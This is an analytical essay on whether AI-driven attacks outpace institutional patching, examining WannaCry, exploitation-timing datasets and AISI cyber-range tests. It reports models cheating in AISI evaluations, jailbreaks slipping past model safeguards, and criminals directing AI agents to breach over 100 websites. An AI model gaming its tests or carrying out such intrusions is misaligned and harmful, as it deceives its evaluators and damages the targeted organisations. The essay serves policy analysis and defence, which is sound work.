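# Can AI progress outrun the security practice of hospitals, utilities and governments?

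## What does it mean for AI to outrun security practice?

Hospitals, utilities and government offices run on software, and software contains mistakes, some of which let an outsider read, alter or shut down what the system should protect. Security practice is the routine work of managing that risk. An organisation keeps a list of its machines, installs corrections as software makers release them, separates sensitive equipment from the rest of the network, trains its staff and, ideally, rehearses its response to a successful attack. Attackers routinely look for mistakes and for organisations that have not yet corrected them. AI systems have become good at finding and exploiting such mistakes, which raises the question of whether attackers will speed up faster than slow-moving institutions can.

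The claim that AI outruns security practice can mean two things, which people often confuse. It can mean that attackers start using a particular flaw before the institution has fixed it, or that new AI capabilities arrive before the institution has reorganised to cope with them. An institution can keep up in one respect and fall behind in the other. The first claim is the easier place to start because much of it can be settled by checking dates.

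### From mistake to installed patch

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. A researcher who finds one in a program that hospitals use will usually report it privately to the program's maker and agree to an embargo, a period of public silence while the maker prepares a patch. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the machines on which someone installs it.

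At some point the flaw gets a public identifier, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). An international programme authorises software makers, research groups and others to assign them. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a body that makes one of its identifiers public to publish the full record within 72 hours. Researchers often treat the record's publication date as the date of disclosure because it is easy to find. But the same rules call for an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so the CVE date need not be the patch date. Anyone comparing two measurements of attackers' speed has to check which date each one starts from.

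When a vulnerability is published, administrators learn what to fix and attackers learn where to look. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. If attackers have one before any patch or public disclosure exists, the flaw is a zero-day. Once there is evidence of real attacks, the flaw may enter a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, such as the one the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains.

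Installing the patch then takes several steps, which Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) set out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, the US government's standard guide to the subject. Staff must first know that the flaw affects their organisation, which requires an up-to-date list of every machine and the software on it. They decide how urgent the patch is, schedule it, obtain it, check that it is genuine and perhaps test it. After installing it, they may have to restart the system, repair anything the patch broke and confirm that it took effect. If patching has to wait, an organisation can use a compensating control, a measure that limits the harm from an unpatched flaw, such as isolating the machine on its own network. Until it installs the patch or uses such a control, it has accepted the risk by default, as Souppaya and Scarfone point out.

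### The exposure window

Two intervals matter for any one flaw. Time to exploit runs from the release of the patch to the first known exploitation, and it is negative if exploitation came first. Time to patch runs from the same release to the day on which a given organisation has installed the fix. (Other starting points are possible, disclosure for instance, but the two have to share one or the subtraction means nothing.) The exposure window is then

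$$\text{exposure} = \max(0,\ \text{time to patch} - \text{time to exploit})$$

An organisation that patches a flaw before anyone exploits it has zero exposure, however long it took. Exposure is therefore a better measure than patching speed alone. A patching routine that has been adequate for years can become inadequate because attackers get faster, even if the organisation changes nothing.

### WannaCry

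The best-known example for hospitals comes from 2017, before AI had any part in such attacks. On 14 March, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. On 12 May, 59 days later, a program called WannaCry began using the flaw to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom in Bitcoin. It badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not its target.

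The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that WannaCry affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and community services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not infected but reported disruption, some because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and others because they shared data with a trust whose systems were down. WannaCry also disabled machines at 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had appointments cancelled.

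Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was already available. Smart (2018), in *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack*, the official review by the health service's chief information officer, found that none of the 80 affected organisations had applied it, although NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had advised them to. The National Audit Office dates NHS Digital's alerts to 17 March and 28 April, while Smart lists one on 25 April, prompted by a specific warning from the telecoms company BT. NHS Digital had no power to compel organisations to act on the alerts. Better firewall settings would also have kept the attack out, even without the patch.

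An organisation that installs patches 43 days after release, a median discussed later with the reasons for slow patching, would have installed the relevant patch 16 days before WannaCry, so its exposure would have been zero. If the attack had come five days after the patch was released, the same organisation would have had an exposure of 38 days.

The 59 days slightly overstate how long defenders had, because they run until WannaCry and other attackers were quicker. The exploit, EternalBlue, was a US National Security Agency tool that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked on 14 April. The security firm Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* describes a quieter campaign that used the leaked exploit to make other people's computers mine cryptocurrency. It had started by 2 May and possibly by 24 April. When Proofpoint's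 researchers put a vulnerable machine on the open internet, this malware took it over within 20 minutes.

There is an even earlier date. Symantec's *Buckeye*, an analysis of an espionage group of that name, traces the use of a related Windows flaw to 31 March 2016, nearly a year before Microsoft fixed it in the same March 2017 bulletin. So the answer for an organisation that patched on day 43 depends on which event counts as the first exploitation:

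| Event counted as first exploitation | Days after the patch | Exposure if patched on day 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Buckeye uses a related flaw (Symantec) | −348 | 391 days |
| Hypothetical fast attack | 5 | 38 days |
| EternalBlue leaks | 31 | 12 days |
| Cryptocurrency campaign, earliest possible start (Proofpoint) | 41 | 2 days |
| Cryptocurrency campaign, latest possible start (Proofpoint) | 49 | 0 |
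| WannaCry | 59 | 0 |

Despite the 391 days of exposure, an ordinary hospital was in little danger from Buckeye's tool, which the group used against a handful of chosen targets in places such as Hong Kong and Belgium. Exposure measures attackers' opportunity, but it doesn't measure how many attackers are around to take it or how much damage they do once inside. If exposure is counted from the start of WannaCry, a doctors' practice that patched on 17 May was exposed for only five days, but it could have lost its computers on the first day.

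Smart puts the share of NHS activity directly affected by WannaCry at 1%, and NHS organisations reported no harm to patients. There is some reason not to treat this as the upper limit of the damage such an attack can do. Nobody counted the cancelled appointments with family doctors or the diverted ambulances, and a security researcher found and triggered a kill switch on the first evening, which stopped WannaCry from locking further devices.

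### Adaptation lag

Patching went fast once the attack had everyone's attention. By 17 May, five days in, NHS teams and their suppliers had rebuilt and patched 95% of the infected doctors' practices, according to Smart. People worked through the weekend, and no organisation can treat every patch that way. But the health service had lacked the arrangements to get this particular fix installed in March, and the episode suggests that installing it was not the hard part.

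Those arrangements change on a different timescale. Adaptation lag is the time an institution needs to change its security practice, as opposed to fixing one flaw. The National Audit Office's account of the WannaCry attack gives several examples. In 2014 the government told trusts to have "robust plans" for leaving Windows XP, by then a legacy system, meaning one still in use that its maker no longer supports. Three years later about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran it, and no patch for those machines existed until after the attack. Two official reviews warned in July 2016 that cyber attacks could cut off access to patient records, but the Department of Health didn't publish its formal response until July 2017, two months after WannaCry. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. NHS bodies had no formal way to check whether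 trusts acted on alerts until they set one up on 12 May, during the attack.

The lag determines how long a bad exposure window keeps recurring. If the time attackers need falls from 59 days to 5, the organisation with the 43-day routine faces a 38-day window on each flaw until it changes that routine. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that some of the necessary changes "might take years to put in place".

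A hospital could install every patch within a day and still be unready for AI that writes a convincing fraudulent message to each employee, or that finds flaws in the hospital's custom software, which no outside vendor patches. Whether institutions adapt in time depends partly on what the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its wide availability.

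Scholars of law and technology already had a name, the "pacing problem", for the general worry that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions around it. The claim is hard to dispute but not very informative, since many lags do no great harm. Security differs because attackers look for lags and profit from finding them.

### The argument

The case for treating all this as a matter for AI safety policy, and not only for IT departments, goes roughly like this:

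1. AI shortens the time that attackers need and makes each attack cheaper.
2. Critical institutions adapt slowly.
3. Defensive AI does not make up the difference for them.
4. The resulting harm can be very large.
5. So safety policy must act on one side or the other, by delaying wide access to the most capable models or by helping institutions adapt sooner.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give the fullest defence of the first three premises. They write about "trailing-edge organizations", which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. They note that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks of release. Such neglect has been a tolerable risk because attacks take skilled human labour and there are far more vulnerable organisations than skilled attackers. If AI supplies the labour, it becomes worthwhile to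 attack targets that used to be too poor or too obscure. The cost of an attack therefore matters separately from the speed of exploitation, because a small utility could face many more attacks even if time to exploit stopped falling. Testing premise 1 means asking how quickly attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws and how much of that speed is due to AI.

The example of one health service in one year is not enough to support Premise 2, which depends on why organisations take weeks or months to apply patches, why fixes reach hospitals and utilities later still, and how quickly governments can change their own systems. The reasons for these delays matter as much as their length. Delays caused by inattention may shrink once attacks become frequent, and Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge organisations to spend more on defence, though probably only after substantial damage. Safety testing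 of medical equipment also delays patches, and that delay will be harder to reduce.

The third premise is where I expect most of the disagreement to lie.

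## How quickly do attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws?

The best-known estimates differ widely. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, estimates that in 2025 attackers began using a flaw on average seven days before its patch came out. The security firm VulnCheck puts the median delay at 80 days for the first half of 2026. The Zero Day Clock, a website, shows the delay falling from more than two years in 2018 to a day or two. All three are based on records of real attacks, but they include different flaws and measure from different dates, and much of the apparent acceleration comes from these choices.

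### Mandiant's minus seven days

Kutscher (2026) gives the estimate of −7 days in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's yearly summary of its investigations. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives earlier values of 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024. The figure is a mean, so a few zero-days exploited long before a patch can pull it below zero even if attackers exploit many other flaws weeks after the patch.

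Mandiant's samples included zero-days from the start, so the fall is not the result of adding them later. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) analysed 60 flaws from January 2018 to September 2019 and found that 58% were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a patch existed. The other 42% were n-days, which attackers first used after the patch was out.

The rule for choosing flaws changed. Metrick and colleagues included any flaw that attackers exploited, or that received its CVE number, during the period. Their sample therefore included two flaws, from 2010 and 2012, that attackers first used in 2019. Mandiant's next published samples included only flaws disclosed in the years under study, which rules out a delay of nine years. In a sample of 60, one flaw exploited eight years after its patch adds about 49 days to the mean. Metrick and colleagues give no mean,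 so it isn't clear whether the 63-day figure includes such cases. If it does, a large part of the later fall comes from the new rule.

The figures for 2021–22 come from Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*, and those for 2023 come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. The last column below is calculated from the counts and percentages in these articles.

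| Period | Flaws in sample | Share that were zero-days | Mean time to exploit | Share of n-days exploited within a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 60 | 58% | 63 days | 64% |
| 2021–22 | 246 | 62% | 32 days | 31% |
| 2023 | 138 | 70% | 5 days | 56% |

Only n-days give an organisation the chance to patch before attacks begin, and their column shows no steady trend. It covers few flaws (about 25, 93 and 41), so I would not read much into the drop before 2022 or the rise after it. The share of n-days that attackers took more than six months to exploit fell from 23 of 93 in 2021–22 to two of 41 in 2023, though flaws from late 2023 had also had less time to turn up as late cases.

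Mandiant's researchers similarly observed that in the 2021–22 figures, attacks on n-days might even have become slightly slower, and that zero-days had pulled the average down. They also showed that the average depends heavily on method. Seven flaws in that sample had no patch, so the researchers had to give them an artificial end date, which raised the mean from 20 days to 32. That 12-day difference is as large as the whole fall from 5 days in 2023 to −7 in 2025.

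The number of zero-days did not climb over those two years either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) of Google's threat intelligence group counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and they see the numbers stabilising. Attackers may have started earlier on each one. But the mean time to exploit also becomes more negative when investigators trace break-ins further back, and CPO Magazine notes that better detection may explain part of the 2023 spike in zero-days.

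Even so, the negative mean describes a real problem. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days, in business server software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Patching could not have stopped the first attacks, though it could have stopped some of the later ones. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches shipped, and three more did so afterwards.

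### How the median can be 80 days

VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is much broader than CISA's. VulnCheck added 884 flaws in 2025, while CISA added 245. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, covers the 495 flaws, of any age, for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June 2026. He measures the time to exploitation from the CVE's publication, not from the patch's release.

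Mandiant's mean and VulnCheck's median are compatible because they cover different sets of flaws. Suppose that attackers start using thirteen flaws in a given year, and that each CVE is published on the same day as the patch. Six of the flaws are new that year. Attacks on four of them begin 40, 20, 10 and 5 days before the patch, and attacks on the other two begin 3 and 30 days after it. The other seven flaws date from earlier years and had been public for 80, 130, 200, 400, 700, 1,200 and 2,000 days before anyone attacked them. A firm that studies only the year's new flaws, as Mandiant did for 2023, reports a mean of −7 days, or seven days before the patch. A firm that lists everything first exploited that year, as VulnCheck does, reports the median of all thirteen, which is 80 days (their mean is 359).

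In Garrity's headline results for 2026, attackers had exploited 23.43% of the flaws on or before the day of CVE publication, down from 28.93% in 2025, which suggests exploitation slowed. But the median delay fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests it sped up. The full spread of delays in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) helps to explain how both changes could happen.

| Delay from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
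|---|---|---|
| None, or exploited before publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed, rising from 38.0% to 38.6%. The median fell because a smaller share of flaws were more than a year old and a larger share were between one and twelve months old.

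That shift can happen without any attacker working faster. The number of published CVEs has been growing quickly (by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months), so attackers have more recent flaws to choose from. Suppose that from each half-year's new flaws, they exploit 30 after 20 days, 16 after 80 days, 14 after 120 days and 40 after 900 days. In a steady state, the catalogue gains 100 flaws per half-year, with a median delay of 120 days. If the number of new flaws then rises by half and attackers keep the same habits, the first three groups grow to 45, 24 and 21 within a few months. The 900-day group is still 40, because those flaws date from before the growth. The catalogue now gains 130 flaws per half-year, with a median delay of 80 days.

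VulnCheck added about 160 flaws more than a year old per half-year in 2025 and 148 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the number that were one to twelve months old grew from about 114 to 156. These counts don't prove that attackers kept the same pace, but a falling median can't show that they sped up.

### The Zero Day Clock

Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig created the Zero Day Clock, which Tom's Hardware presented as a measure of AI's effect on software security. More than a hundred security professionals have signed its call to action. For each flaw with confirmed exploitation, the site measures the time from the CVE's publication to the first sign of exploitation, then groups the results by the year in the CVE number. The table below shows some of the results from Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* as of May 2026. The figures in the last column come from multiplying out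 the site's percentages.

| Year in CVE number | Exploited flaws | Median delay (days) | Exploited on or before publication | Number of such flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 19% | 52 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 31% | 151 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 42% | 212 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 48% | 298 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 54% | 261 |
| 2026 (to May) | 44 | 0.0 | 68% | 30 |

The site's mean fell even further, from 830 days for 2018 to 2.4 for 2026.

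About 74% of the Clock's exploitation dates come from VulnCheck's catalogue, according to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*. Epp and Garrity therefore use largely the same records but group them differently, and for 2025 Epp gets a median time to exploitation of zero days while Garrity gets 120. As a signatory, Garrity states that exploitation continues to accelerate, but in *State of Exploitation 2026*, his review of the full year 2025, he calls the timing of exploitation "highly consistent" with 2024 (Garrity, 2026).

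Epp's grouping gives recent flaws less time to show a long delay. Suppose that attackers exploit ten of each year's flaws, five of them after 1 day and five after 400 days, and that this never changes. For a year long past, all ten are on record and the mean delay is

$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 5 \times 400}{10} = 200.5\ \text{days}$$

For flaws that researchers have watched for only six months, the five slower exploits haven't happened yet. The record contains only the five flaws exploited after 1 day, so the mean delay is 1 day. The median falls by the same amount, and the share of recorded flaws exploited within a day rises from 50% to 100%. A chart comparing the two years would show a steep drop in the delay.

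A flaw from early 2018 had eight years in which to produce a late first attack and a long delay. A flaw from January 2026 had at most about 130 days when the table was drawn up. The site does list this bias among its limitations, for 2025 and 2026, but earlier years suffer from it too, to a decreasing degree. It also matters for the site's forecasts. An earlier version of the method, also published by Zero Day Clock, fits a curve to the yearly medians,

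$$\text{TTE}(\text{year}) = a\,e^{-b(\text{year} - 2018)}$$

where TTE is the time to exploit and *a* and *b* are whatever constants fit best. If the medians shrink partly because the time for watching shrinks, the curve carries that shrinkage into the future. The forecast of a one-minute delay in 2028 comes from such an extrapolation.

Brian Martin, writing as Jericho, makes three further criticisms in *Zero Day Clock*. Martin works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database that competes with the Clock's sources, so he has some professional interest in saying that free data are not good enough, but readers can check his criticisms.

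Martin found that the site defined the time to exploitation in two ways, as the time from CVE publication to confirmed exploitation and as the time from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. Working exploit code can exist for months before anyone attacks with it, if anyone ever does. The site used to count the date when demonstration code appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as the exploit date. Epp has since restricted the data to flaws with confirmed attacks, which answers part of the objection. But for flaws from before 2022, the site still uses the date of exploit code when it has no good date for an attack. These substitutes make up 19% of all its exploitation dates.

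Martin also complains that a CVE's date is not the date of disclosure. The extreme case is a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 but has a CVE number from 1999. Smaller gaps distort the statistics more. Suppose a software maker announces and patches a flaw on 1 March, attackers start exploiting it on 5 March, and the CVE appears on 10 March. Defenders had four days to patch, but the Clock records −5 days and counts the flaw as a zero-day. Martin reports that the site showed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB had 89. Google counted 78, which is much closer to VulnDB's figure.

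The third criticism is that thin records make the early delays too long. Hardly anyone kept systematic lists of exploited flaws in 2018, and CISA's catalogue only opened in November 2021 (not October 2022, as Martin writes). If attackers used a flaw within a week of its publication in June 2018, but the first dated record of this is its entry in the new catalogue, the data show a delay of about 1,250 days. Incomplete observation also distorts the recent delays, making them too short. Martin concludes that the chart "shows more of a data skew than anything else", but concedes that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data.

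In the Clock's data, the number of flaws exploited on or before publication roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, then dipped in 2025. The increase is harder to explain away because a flaw doesn't need years of watching to qualify, but better records probably account for a good part of it. Garrity traces the growth in exploited CVEs from 2024 largely to add-ons for WordPress, the website software, after three security firms began assigning CVEs to them in large numbers. Google's zero-day count, which uses a narrower and more careful definition, stayed between 60 and 100 a year.

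### The share that attackers exploit

These delays cover only the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The number of flaws VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in that period. Many of the added flaws were older, so this isn't exactly the share of new CVEs that were exploited, but it gives the right order of magnitude. It also implies about 35,000 new CVEs, of which attackers exploited roughly one in 300 on or before the day of publication and about one in 180 within a month.

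At that rate, a hospital group whose software accumulates 1,000 typical new CVEs in half a year would face about 14 exploited flaws, three of them exploited by publication day. If its managers took the Clock's median of zero as a deadline for every patch, they would rush all 1,000 to fix the few that attackers exploit. Publicity is a poor guide to which flaws those are. In Mandiant's 2023 data, 58% of the flaws that got media coverage and 72% of those with public exploit code had no known use by attackers.

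The share of flaws that attackers exploit could matter more than how quickly they do it. Caleb Sima of the security firm WhiteRabbit, another of the Clock's signatories, says under 5% of flaws are weaponized and warns that AI could raise that to 60%. The hospital group would then face 600 weaponized flaws in half a year, and it would help little if the delay before exploitation stayed at 80 days. So far the share of flaws exploited has fallen, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4%, because the number of published flaws has grown much faster than the number exploited.

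The true share of flaws that are exploited is certainly higher than the recorded share, since nobody sees every attack. In Martin's comparison, VulnDB lists 6,810 exploited flaws and VulnCheck lists 4,621. More than 800 of those in VulnDB have no CVE. Even if records miss that many exploited flaws, the share would still be in the low single digits.

### Counting over equal periods

Counts of exploited flaws are most comparable when every group of flaws has had the same time to come under attack. Using a fixed window, Garrity counted the CVEs published in a half-year that showed signs of exploitation within 31 days. The count was about 200 for the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The latest figure may still rise, because evidence of attacks often surfaces late. Garrity also says it is too early to know whether exploitation will eventually rise with the surge in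 published flaws.

Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, has the best evidence on the other side. It counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores and confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. That is a large increase in the flaws that organisations most need to fix, but it doesn't show that attackers exploited them faster. Rapid7 also reports a shorter median time from publication to a flaw's entry in CISA's catalogue, but that partly depends on how promptly CISA adds entries.

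I think the safest reading is that very fast exploitation is real but not new. Most of the flaws in Mandiant's sample were already zero-days in 2018–19, and the share of flaws in VulnCheck's data exploited by publication day was 23.6% in 2024, then 29%, then 23%. Attackers may well be exploiting more of the most serious flaws. But given the criticisms, we can't conclude that the typical delay has fallen from years to a day, or that attacks on patched flaws have steadily become faster. None of these records runs past June 2026, so they can't rule out a change since then.

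In the first half of 2026, an organisation that installed each fix 43 days after the CVE appeared would have been too late for between 39% and 50% of the flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue. Patching within a day of publication would have cut that to about 23%, the share that attackers had exploited by publication day. About 30% of the flaws had been public for more than a year before the first known attack, and those mainly threaten organisations that are years behind on patching.

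## How much has AI sped up attacks?

Records of exploited flaws show when attacks began but not whether the attackers used AI, so it helps to look separately at how models perform in tests, how people have used them, and whether attacks as a whole have changed. Models have improved very quickly in tests. Investigators have also caught criminals using AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating other software, to break into large numbers of companies. Overall attack statistics changed much less, at least up to mid-2026.

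### Finding flaws and writing exploits

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses small, self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. As AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains, each task has a length, meaning the time a human expert would need for it. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

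$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of AI models was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Two new models then beat both trends. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Seven months of growth at the faster rate would raise that to about 45 minutes. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI first reported on in April 2026, solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt.

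Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had few human timings for them. The longest takes 12 hours, so the test can't measure how well models would do on longer tasks. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), which lowers scores. On the other hand, AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may be due more to shortcuts than to skill. The trend before Mythos Preview doesn't depend on any one model, though. Leaving out a single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results from the research nonprofit METR imply 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

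Irregular, an outside evaluator, has tested newer models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| The same, medium | 15% | 30% |
| The same, hard | 17% | 39% |
| The same, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying out a complete attack | 27% | 59% |

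The older model scored about the same on the easy, medium and hard challenges, so those labels can't be very good measures of difficulty. But the newer model did better in all three groups, and neither model could solve the elite challenges.

The exposure window depends most directly on a narrower skill, turning a published flaw into a working exploit. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests this skill, but only 39.0% after OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have done better on the original test because it had read public accounts of the older flaws during training. The lower score is more relevant to a hospital worried about last month's patches. On ExploitGym, a harder test, the model scored 42.4%.

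A model that could exploit every new flaw would not make all of them dangerous. Mandiant knew of no attacks on most of the flaws with public exploit code, so writing exploits faster leaves systems exposed for longer only when attackers were waiting for an exploit.

### Breaking into simulated networks

An intruder also has to get from the first machine to the ones that matter. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model works through without human help. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts inside a small company network and must complete 32 steps. Human professionals need about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos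 Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI notes that these ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, helped review the design. Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in, unlike The Last Ones, which contained a weak route for the model to find. The company's office, management and research systems were separate, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and administrators worked from a dedicated machine. The models' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

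AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
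| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score ($0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$). But luck can't plausibly explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's record and that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July. AISI was also struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

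Zero Energy lacked several defences that a well-run company would have. It had automated protection on individual machines but no security team watching for intruders, so AISI didn't learn whether the models could avoid detection. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The software had no patches issued since the start of September. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the GPT-6.2 Astra runs to 10–13 November, so the network was at least ten weeks behind on patches.

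A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. They still had no passwords, but their position was closer to that of an intruder who already has a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence about what happens after the first break-in, but much weaker evidence about the break-in itself.

Some of these gaps make the test more like an ordinary institution. An organisation on the 43-day patching routine from the WannaCry example would be only somewhat better patched than the test network, and a trailing-edge one might be worse. Many small organisations also have nobody watching the network at night, and a median run of 15.4 hours could start in the evening and finish by mid-morning the next day. Real networks are larger and contain old equipment and real users, which gives an intruder more to work through but also more ways in.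 According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

Because of the results, the NCSC told organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argues that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

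### Who can use these abilities

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer should not get the same help. OpenAI classes a model's cyber ability as "Critical", its top level, if the model can find and exploit new flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Thesis9 reports that both GPT-6.2 models meet this threshold, and that only approved security users get the version with fewer refusals.

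OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still worked. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, so the success of one request doesn't mean that an attacker can finish a two-day operation.

Such monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best of these were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model, on three new ranges with stronger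 defences, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, which gave attackers without special access comparable abilities about five months after Mythos 5. That delay is one rough measure of Toner's adaptation buffer.

The gap can be smaller in practice, because a model's performance also depends on its harness, the software that feeds it instructions and runs its tools. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap.

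### What criminals have done

In autumn 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, scanned the internet for accidentally exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for running AI agents. Fagerland found about two dozen in malicious use and could watch the attackers at work. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the most prolific attacker. Starting on 25 September, this hacker used instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters to direct the agents to attack e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded with over 100, including sites belonging to the manufacturers Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins.

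The campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens from DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code, or about $4 for each site attempted and $50 for each one breached. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, so the agents spent some 2,300 hours on the successful ones alone. If a person needed as long for each site, the same work would take more than a year of 40-hour weeks. The agents did it in about three weeks by working on many sites at once.

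AI let one person run more attacks in this case and made each one cheaper, as Murphy and Stone had expected, though no single attack was especially fast. If a skilled human attacker's time is worth $50 an hour, 23 hours of work costs $1,150. A site from which the attacker expects to make $200 isn't worth attacking at that price, but it is at $50 per breach.

The campaign probably did less damage than the number of victims suggests. SharkNinja said its breached site was standalone and carried only product support information, and Deere had found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive data. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Breaking into a public website is also much easier than controlling a hospital's internal network. Fagerland could observe only attackers careless enough to leave their own tools exposed, so nobody can estimate from this sample how many others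 work the same way.

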